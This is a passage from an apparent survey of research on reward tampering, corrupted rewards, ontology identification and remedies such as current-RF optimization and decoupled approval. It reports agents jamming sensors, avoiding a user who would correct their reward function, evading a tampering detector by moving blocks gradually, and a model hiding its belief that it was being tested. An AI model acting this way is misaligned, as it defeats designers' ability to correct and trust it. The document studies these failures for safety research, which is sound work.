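In Everitt and Hutter's worked example, the possible rewards are -1, 0 and 1. The agent can choose between a neutral position and a lost game, and it can also choose any delusion function. It considers two utility functions, and the more probable one is correct:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | -1 |
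| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unconstrained agent loses the game on purpose and jams its sensors so that they always read 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost game the value 1, so the agent discards $u_1$ and becomes certain that losing is good. It therefore values this choice at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position with working sensors. The agent has steered its beliefs toward the less probable utility function because that function is easier to satisfy.

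The constraint forbids this because, in the lost game with jammed sensors, $B(1\mid s)$ is 1 but $C(1\mid s)$ is only 1/3. Losing by any permitted action is worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, which is less than the neutral position's value of 0, so the agent does not lose on purpose.

Everitt and Hutter add that the constraint permits two delusions here, one that turns every reward into 0 and one that swaps 1 and -1. By their own definition, this is correct only for the neutral position, where the inner reward is certain to be 0 and both delusions leave it at 0. In the lost game, neither delusion passes the test:

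| Lost game | Probability of -1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by $C$ | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Working sensors | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Every reward becomes 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and -1 swapped | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The slip does not affect their conclusion, and fortunately the definition is stricter than the example suggests. Losing with the signs swapped has an expected reward of $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$, so the agent would prefer it to the neutral position if it could do this.

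The constraint would permit the swap if $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally probable, because both rows would then be one half, zero and one half. The agent would gain nothing from swapping the signs, but if it did so anyway and lost the game, it would observe a reward of 1 and become certain of the wrong utility function. The theorem removes the agent's motive to delude itself but doesn't guarantee that every permitted action is honest. Everitt and Hutter also rely on the assumption that sensors keep working unless the agent deliberately interferes with them.

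### The experiment and what it assumed

Everitt and Hutter also tested the method in a toy world with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversed in sign, stuck at -3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were integers from -3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agent could go directly to any state.

An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with its sensors stuck at 3. The VRL agent inferred its prior over utility functions from two states where the experimenters knew the sensors worked, then chose among the permitted actions. Under most settings, only states with working sensors were permitted. The sign reversal usually failed the test because the prior was not symmetrical, as in the lost chess game.

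The experiment confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. It doesn't show that a learning agent could learn suitable beliefs, because Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from a prior over the same ten utility functions and a correct description of all four sensor conditions.

Finding a consistent prior is the main practical difficulty. If the designers start from $B$, each honest state $s$ gives them one equation for each possible reward $r$, in which $B(r\mid s)$ must equal the total prior probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The number of honest states has to be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of rewards. With ten functions and seven rewards, at least two are needed, and two well-chosen states were enough in the experiment. A realistic pool of utility functions would be vastly larger, and there might be no prior over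 it that fits $B$ exactly.

The designers could instead start from $C$ and construct $B$ to match, but they would then have to describe how every state of the world distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that anyone who could do this could simply have the agent maximize the inner reward.

The constraint also applies to every state that an action might lead to, however improbable. If every action carried a one-in-a-million risk of a jammed sensor, the agent would have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and ask whether a constraint that holds only on average would be enough.

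The theorem has two further limits. It applies to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not address an agent that could prepare a delusion over many steps. It also does not restrict which utility functions the agent considers. If one of them assigns value to the sensors' reports themselves, the agent may still wirehead to satisfy it, unless that function has a low enough prior probability. The agent cannot use rewards to rule out such a function, because it fits whatever the agent observes.

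### When the reward is already corrupt

A reward can be misleading even if the agent has never tampered with its sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward may be wrong from the start. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. A software bug, a supervisor's mistake or tampering could cause the corruption. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment would.

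One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. Suppose it also observes a reward of 1 for baking cakes. Cakes may be worth 1 and showers 0, or showers may be worth 1 and the reward for baking may be corrupt. The robot would observe the same rewards in both worlds. If it spends a fraction $x$ of its time in the shower, its regret per step is $x$ if cakes are the valuable option and $1-x$ if showers are, so its regret is at least one half in at least one of these worlds.

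The general proof uses the same trick. Every world has a mirror image in which each true reward $\dot r$ becomes $1-\dot r$ and the corruption function cancels out the change. An agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If every pattern of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent, however it learns, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

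Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can go to any state and stay there, that most states are fairly valuable, and that at most a few are corrupt. Two corrupt states are still enough to defeat both an ordinary reward maximizer and an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.9 per step in the worst case.

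The agent that treats reward as evidence fails because it eventually settles on a favorite state. In some other world with the same observed rewards, the reward in that state is corrupt and the state is worth only 0.1, while a different state is worth 1. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it stays where it is in both.

This worst-case result does not contradict the VRL theorem, which assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent interferes and that the designers know some states where they are accurate. An agent that maximizes expected true reward does as well on average as any agent could if its prior beliefs about corruption are right. If those beliefs are wrong, ordinary reward may never correct them.

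### What richer feedback adds

With ordinary reward, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a state corrupts its own reward, no feedback from other states can contradict it. Everitt and his coauthors therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another.

Their simplest example has two states, of which at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives a report of both states' rewards, and both reports give the rewards as 0 and 1. If either number were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can be sure the numbers are right. An ordinary reinforcement learner would observe only a 0 in one state and a 1 in the other. One of these observations might be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

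More generally, suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get a report from a state that is known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q=2$, for example, five reports are enough, because at most two can be false and the majority must be right. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

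This result lets us compare sources of feedback. Ordinary reward meets the condition only if there is no corruption. A supervisor in a secure laboratory could evaluate any situation the agent might describe, including what it did in the shower. Stories can also describe almost any state, and the agent can hear them in many places. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining several sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, other people's behavior, stories and their parents' judgments.

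An agent that infers values by watching a person act is a borderline case. A person's choice is mainly evidence about the states that person can easily reach, so there may be too few independent observations to outweigh a corrupt one. Some researchers had argued that these agents were safe from reward corruption because they had no incentive to corrupt their evidence. The 2017 paper gives a two-state counterexample in which the agent always misperceives what the person does in one state. All the evidence about the person's preferences comes from that state, and the agent concludes that it should stay there.

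The positive result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who is wrong about showers wherever the agent asks. It also assumes that the corruption stays fixed. Everitt and his coauthors leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box around itself, the case that worried Ring and Orseau.

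Without richer feedback, an agent can limit the damage by not maximizing so hard. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and the environment is as easy as in the earlier theorem, a quantilizer with a suitable threshold has an average regret of at most about 0.06.

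Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of less than 0.01, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizer had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With a single goal tile, the best quantilizer's true reward was only 0.38, and its results varied widely between runs, because there were far fewer good tiles to land on.

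## How can a utility function refer to things in a learned model?

Suppose designers want an agent to make diamonds, so they tell it to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. An agent of Hibbard's type cannot use this instruction until it has learned a model of the world and something has identified the carbon atoms in that model. The agent chooses its model for being short and fitting the history, so the model might have no variable for atoms, and any such variable would be unlabeled.

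The other designs face the same difficulty. Dewey's designer has to build the knowledge of what diamonds are into a function of histories. Mennen's designer has to recognize diamonds in every possible program, and Everitt and Hutter assume a pool of utility functions that already refer to states of the world. A reward maximizer avoids the difficulty. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that an agent's possible inputs stay the same however much it revises its picture of the world, so a goal defined on inputs always makes sense. He rejects this approach anyway, because a reward is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world.

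### Matching descriptions to the model

Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model themselves and write the utility function in terms of its parts. If they know nothing, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard argues that other approaches do no better in that case. A utility function of observations also requires some idea of what the observations mean, and a reward that accurately guides the agent already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment.

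Designers know that the physical world contains people, companies and pollutants, but they cannot program a full model of it. Hibbard proposes that they write specifications of such things, which the agent later matches to structures in the model it learns. A specification can be a text, an image, a sound, a table of numbers or "virtually anything". For a person, it might include a name, an address, a physical description and photographs. If a utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find the structures in its model that match John Smith and his health. Hibbard thinks people similarly learn a model of the world first and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

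He assumes that the utility function includes an algorithm for the matching, without saying how it would work, and cites research on recognizing people and objects. But recognizing John Smith in a photograph is easier in one respect than recognizing him in a program, because the designers know what format a photograph has, while the program's variables take whatever form the agent's search found.

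In Hibbard's example of a variable the agent never sees, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because exactly one variable fits. Hibbard acknowledges that none or several might fit. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding one. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the world to write specifications flexible enough to find a match.

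A specification can also match exactly one thing that is the wrong thing. If the agent in the guessing game never learned what its delusion box does, its specification, "the environment variable that is observed", would fit a false variable perfectly.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes this kind of flaw in an earlier proposal of Hibbard's. In 2001, Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then having a more intelligent system maximize recognized happiness. Soares objects that the result would mostly be huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recognizer. Hibbard later accepted the criticism.

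### When atoms disappear from the model

Even a correct match can stop working when the agent learns more. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They think of the world as made of atoms, so they label possible outcomes by the number of suitably bonded carbon atoms. They also look at the system's first model and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. When the system discovers nuclear physics, the basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

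The system still acts, but Soares says its actions depend entirely on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Suppose it is 99.9999 percent sure of the new physics and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to a world that contains fundamental carbon atoms. One plan would make 1,000 diamonds if the new physics is right and none otherwise. Another would make 10 diamonds if the world contains fundamental carbon atoms and none otherwise. The tool counts zero diamonds in every outcome under the new physics, so the first plan scores 0, the second scores 0.00001, and the system chooses the second.

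A better system would work out that the nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms. Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the general task of finding the things in the agent's current model that the designers' labels refer to. An ontology here is the set of things that exist according to a model.

Hibbard's agent could lose its match suddenly because it keeps only the most probable program, and a few more observations can make it switch to one with completely different variables. Hibbard accepts that matches may change as the agent learns, but gives no method for ensuring that the new match means the same as the old one.

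Soares suggests keeping the labeled examples and reinterpreting them whenever the model improves. The new physics must also explain the observations that the programmers labeled "diamond", so the label could move to whatever causes them in the new model. He considers this promising but far from a formal method. He also suspects that it requires models with several levels of description. People rarely think of ordinary objects as collections of atoms, and a label attached to stones might survive a change in the theory of what stones are made of.

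### Translating a utility function

de Blanc had already proposed a method for a simpler version of the problem. He called the situation an ontological crisis: an agent has a utility function defined on the states of an old model, $O_0$, but now believes a new model, $O_1$. His solution is to find a translation $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of a state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

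Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table of probabilities $T^x$ gives the next state, and another table, $A$, gives what the agent observes in each state. de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. He chooses the pair that minimizes

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big).$$

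Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The first term compares two ways of predicting the result of an action. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the present state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back. The second term checks that translated states lead to the same observations, and the other two terms repeat these tests in reverse. (de Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in both observation terms, which makes the sizes of the tables disagree. The version above follows his description in words.)

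He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, gave the translation in the first two columns below. The last column applies the same translation to an agent that wants to stand in the third of the four cells.

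| New cell | Old cell | New utility if the goal was the right end | New utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as one would hope. For the other agent, the translation is reasonable but not obviously correct, because the third cell from the left could just as naturally remain the third cell from the left.

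de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has $2^{100}$ states, so a translation between two such models would need a table with $2^{200}$ entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He wanted mainly to interest other people in the problem.

A deeper problem is that matching models by their predictions can carry the old model's errors into the new utility function. Suppose the cleaning robot starts with two states, a clean room and a dirty room, and believes that its camera is never wrong. It then discovers a third state, in which the room is dirty but a photograph covers the lens, so the camera always reads "clean". In the old model a dirty room never produces that reading, so translating the new state entirely into "dirty" would make the second term of de Blanc's formula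 infinite. Every translation with a finite score therefore gives the covered lens at least part of the utility of a clean room. The designers would say that the old model was wrong about cameras, but the formula doesn't take into account what they intended.

### Easy and hard wireheading

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* says that observation-utility agents solve the "easy problem of wireheading" because they use their evaluating subsystem to assess plans and so have no reason to hack it. This assumes that someone has built a subsystem that evaluates plans correctly.

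Demski's hard problem arises when nobody can build the utility function directly. The designers might want an agent to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to manipulate that person into being easy to satisfy. Making the agent uncertain about its utility function, as Dewey proposed, does not solve this problem, because the designers still have to specify what the uncertainty is about and what counts as evidence.

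The delusion box problem also has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box correctly, and a model-based utility function handles it. But no agent has a perfect model, and in the hard version the agent must avoid anything that works like a delusion box when its model does not represent it as one.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* locates the difficulty in people's own models of the world. People mostly value things they don't observe. For example, they want strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to seem happy. But the happiness of strangers is a hidden variable in a person's model, and such variables need not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

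The pointers problem is to determine what it means for variables in a person's model to correspond to things in the world or in another agent's model, and which things, if any, they correspond to. An AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own better model, the things the person values may not be defined in that model. The diamond programmers have this problem before their system learns any nuclear physics, because people valued diamonds long before anyone knew that they consisted of carbon.

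Wentworth thinks there is hope for some cases. Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. An alien or an AI with a very different model could recognize this pattern because it is useful for prediction. The same should be true of diamonds but not of ghosts.

Asking people directly does not solve the problem. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they may overlook a genocide that the pictures barely show. When they notice one, it is probably through news reports, so the AI might learn that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they might not be able to predict the results. Wentworth adds that some actions might not fit people's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted the models of premodern thinkers.

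Language models suggest a simpler answer, which is to say "diamond" and rely on the AI to know what the word means. That would make Hibbard's text specifications far more realistic than they were in 2012. But an AI that understands a word won't necessarily pursue what it refers to. An agent trained to make its designers say "that's a diamond" could understand the word perfectly and still give them glass that looks like diamond.

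### Finding variables in neural networks

Hibbard's agent needs its model to contain a usable variable for what the designers care about, but accurate prediction does not ensure this. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) states that, without further conditions, a learned representation is not guaranteed to reflect the true variables, even with infinite data and computation.

*DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. Under certain assumptions, an existing training method called LeJEPA recovers the whole state of the world, but only up to a linear transformation, so each learned variable can be a mixture of several real ones. Suppose one learned variable is the cup's position plus the knife's, and another is the cup's minus the knife's. Together they contain everything the robot needs to know. But if it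 lowers only the first variable by 2, it moves both the cup and the knife by 1.

*DSReg* presents a training method that provably separates such mixtures into individual variables, but someone must still work out which variable is the cup. If the designers have labeled examples, they could instead keep the mixture and find the right combination, which here is half the sum of the two learned variables. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can also identify hidden concepts, whatever they are, from differences between classes, if the classes are diverse enough. For diamonds, that might mean comparing them with graphite, glass and other clear stones.

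Large language models offer some encouraging evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that most of their individual neurons are understandable. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the neuron responses had one main job and another 7 percent had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. These weak responses hardly affect a person's understanding of the neuron, but they could matter a lot if an agent tried to maximize the neuron's output.

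Other researchers read a model's internal activity with separate tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice, so they averaged the activity over a whole turn of conversation. When a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary features were about arithmetic and digits, but the averaged ones corresponded to an incorrect answer to a number puzzle. This resembles Soares's point about levels of description, since the feature someone wants may appear only at a coarser level.

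A plausible interpretation of a learned model can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues point out that several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give convincing explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

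The most ambitious goal, a complete account of how a network works, has become less of a priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Lindsey adds that the need for monitors that inspect this activity directly is becoming more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

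*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One language model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Another tool reads out concepts at a network's intermediate layers, and *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports an improved version that more reliably finds the hidden variables a model uses in its reasoning.

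These tools answer questions that people ask about a model. Hibbard's design would need to put the answers inside a utility function that an agent maximizes, which is much more demanding. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize. Suppose a diamond detector is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and gives that plan a far higher score than any plan it scores correctly. As a monitor, it would be right 99.9 percent of the time. But if an agent used it to compare 10,000 plans, the detector would overrate about ten of them, and the agent would choose one of those ten.

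### What Hibbard's design would need

For the diamond maker, a usable matching procedure would take a description or a set of labeled samples and find the right variable, or combination of variables, in a model whose form the designers did not choose. It would report when nothing fits and ask the designers to choose when several candidates fit. Soares warns that even asking good questions may be hard, since a system that has learned about human happiness from examples might spend weeks asking about wind and elevation before it asks whether the people need to have brains.

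The designers could test a match by changing the variable and seeing what the model predicts. Increasing the amount of diamond should make the model predict more stones that scratch glass, without changing its predictions about unrelated objects. The count should stay at zero for imitations and altered sensors, including kinds not among the examples. Following Méloux and colleagues, the designers should also check that the procedure does not find an equally convincing "diamond variable" in a random network.

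They could also train one model that describes the world in atoms and another that describes it in protons, neutrons and electrons, then run the procedure on both. If the two counts differ for the same stones, the match would no longer hold after the discovery that Soares describes.

The match is tested hardest when a capable agent searches for the plans that score highest under it. Hibbard's argument about the delusion box doesn't address this problem, because it shows only that the agent wants accurate information about whatever variable its utility function uses. If that variable also counts a kind of glass, the agent will keep its sensors working and still fill the warehouse with glass.

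## Have these designs worked in trained agents?

Tests on trained agents are few and recent. The test closest to these designs, from 2026, used current-utility evaluation to keep small neural networks from exploiting planted flaws in seven simulated tasks. However, the experimenters supplied clean starting data and, in most tasks, a correct model of the world. Experiments from 2020 measured how much ordinary agents tamper and tried a different remedy. Both the 2026 and 2020 work drew on *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which Everitt and Hutter released in 2019 and revised with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna in 2021. The paper turns agents proposed in theory into design principles for reinforcement learning.

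### Two kinds of tampering

An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. For example, some versions of *Super Mario World* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could give itself any score. An agent tampers with the function's inputs if it feeds the program false information without changing the program itself. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. In an agent with its own utility function, the corresponding failures are rewriting that function and covering its camera.

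Neither kind includes ordinary gaming. If a reward function rewards something its designers didn't want, an agent can get that reward without interfering with anything.

Everitt and his coauthors draw causal influence diagrams to find out which designs give an agent a motive to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence a circle only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that circle, to a diamond. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such chain runs from an action to the later reward function and on to the later reward. A design that breaks the chain removes the motive, however capable the agent is. But an unbroken chain doesn't prove a motive exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

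Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, apply the same method to a range of safety proposals. They concede that the utility in these diagrams is "a kind of fiction" for an agent that has finished training and no longer receives reward. They assume that such an agent still acts as if it were maximizing its training reward.

### Current-RF optimization

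In this literature, current-utility evaluation is called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ the reward function installed at that time. At time $k$, an ordinary reward maximizer and a current-RF agent maximize the expected values of

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_k).$$

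The only difference is the subscript on $\theta$. The current-RF agent scores every future state with its current reward function, so later replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards would not raise the scores it assigns now.

The illustration is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but they have installed a function that rewards rocks instead. The function gets corrected if the agent passes the square where the user stands. Two other squares are switches that reverse the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds. Five designs behave differently:

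| Design | How it judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | By whichever function will be installed at each step | Makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-RF agent that considers changes | By its present function, expecting a new function to change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| Current-RF agent that ignores changes | By its present function, as if that function would control all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and gathers diamonds |
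| Direct learner | By its beliefs about the function the designers intended | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual agent | By the function it would have if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

These outcomes come from reasoning about ideal agents. Everitt and his coauthors did not train any.

The agent that considers changes is the realistic agent of 2016, and it protects the designers' mistake. The agent that ignores changes resembles the ignorant agent, whose indifference looked like a defect because it would not guard itself against damage. Here, that indifference lets the user correct the agent. But the agent does not seek correction, and it passes the user only because walking around would be a detour. If the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks. It can also waste effort by pushing rocks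 into the goal area and then removing them after the correction.

The direct learner and the counterfactual agent plan for corrections, but their incentive to gain information might be strong enough that they interrogate the user by force. They might also ignore a real correction that they treat as uninformative. Everitt and his coauthors therefore suggest combining designs into an agent that learns the intended function but ignores possible changes to the learning process, so that the user can still replace that process if it goes wrong.

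These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change the function to convince others that it will cooperate, much as Omohundro's agent might add a desire for revenge. The results also assume that the function scores states of the world, not the agent's future reward functions. For the agent that considers changes, the function must also carry no information about the world, because the agent might then modify it just to learn from the user's reaction.

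Q-learning may naturally ignore changes because it estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best-looking action will follow, whatever the agent really does next. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action that actually follows, may naturally consider changes.

### False inputs

None of this stops an agent from covering its camera, because a covered camera leaves the reward function unchanged. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares near it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the lens, by visiting a special square. An ordinary reward maximizer fills its view with fakes and then stands by the goal.

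A function of the whole history, as in Dewey's design, can prevent this. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, the designers can reward the agent only as long as it follows that sequence. In the grid, the sequence is one step up, some steps to the right and then stopping. But designers who know the right sequence could program the agent to follow it.

The alternative, here called belief-based rewards, is Hibbard's method of scoring the agent's estimate of the world. It works in the grid because the agent sees correctly at first, and adding a fifth fake clears all the fakes. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict future views accurately. If no observation could reveal where the diamonds were, training the model to predict observations would not encourage it to track them.

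Belief-based rewards also create a new problem, because training can change how the agent's model represents its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure the room is clean, and its model represents this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the agent to make the room dirty. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to stop its model from changing, which could mean refusing to learn. An agent that ignores such changes has no such motive, but someone still has to make sure the reward function reads the new representation correctly.

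Belief-based rewards and current-RF optimization can be combined, and the resulting diagram has no causal chain that gives the agent a motive for either kind of tampering. The designers still have to write a reward function that correctly interprets the agent's beliefs, which is again the problem of ontology identification.

### A laboratory for tampering

Most simulated environments cannot show whether an agent would tamper with its reward, because the reward arrives through software that the agent's actions can't affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection. In its three-dimensional world, an agent collects apples and reads its reward from a "register", a pair of movable blocks whose distance apart encodes the number. Pushing one block changes the reward for a single step, while pushing the other shifts every later reward.

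In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting the large apple ends the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.

*REALab* did not test current-RF optimization. Each register holds only one number, and Kumar and colleagues point out that current-RF optimization needs to send much more information than that between the agent and whoever provides the feedback. The agent also can't rewrite its own code, and its task has nothing to do with the blocks. When the blocks were too far away, agents never discovered that they could move them, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance. Kumar and colleagues recommend *REALab* as a unit test. Developers should worry if their design fails it, but an agent that passes could still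 tamper in the real world.

### Decoupled approval

*REALab* tested decoupled approval as a remedy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed this method for ordinary deep learning algorithms in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, and the agent tries to maximize this rating one step at a time. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating then changes only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

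For example, suppose an agent chooses "work" or "tamper" with equal probability. The supervisor rates work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 points to any rating that arrives while it is happening. If the agent received ratings for what it had just done, tampering would score 10 and work 1. With decoupling, the agent is tampering half the time whichever action it asks about, so both average ratings rise by 5. Work averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

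In general, if the agent asks about action $k$ and the corruption adds $c$ to the true rating $\delta(s,k)$, the average update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ depends on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of $k$, and $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ averages to zero over the policy's choices.

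The proof requires corruption to raise or lower all ratings equally. If tampering instead added 10 points only to ratings of tampering, then in the example tampering would average 5 and work 1, so the agent would learn to tamper. If the agent initially tampered less than 10 percent of the time, work would still have the higher average rating. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can still succeed when such self-promoting actions are rare.

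They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
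| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from maximizing approval one step at a time. An agent that does this will use the blocks if its normal route takes it past them, but it will not go out of its way to reach them.

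The penalty failed for the reason Mennen gave in 2012. When tested on a separate ordinary agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

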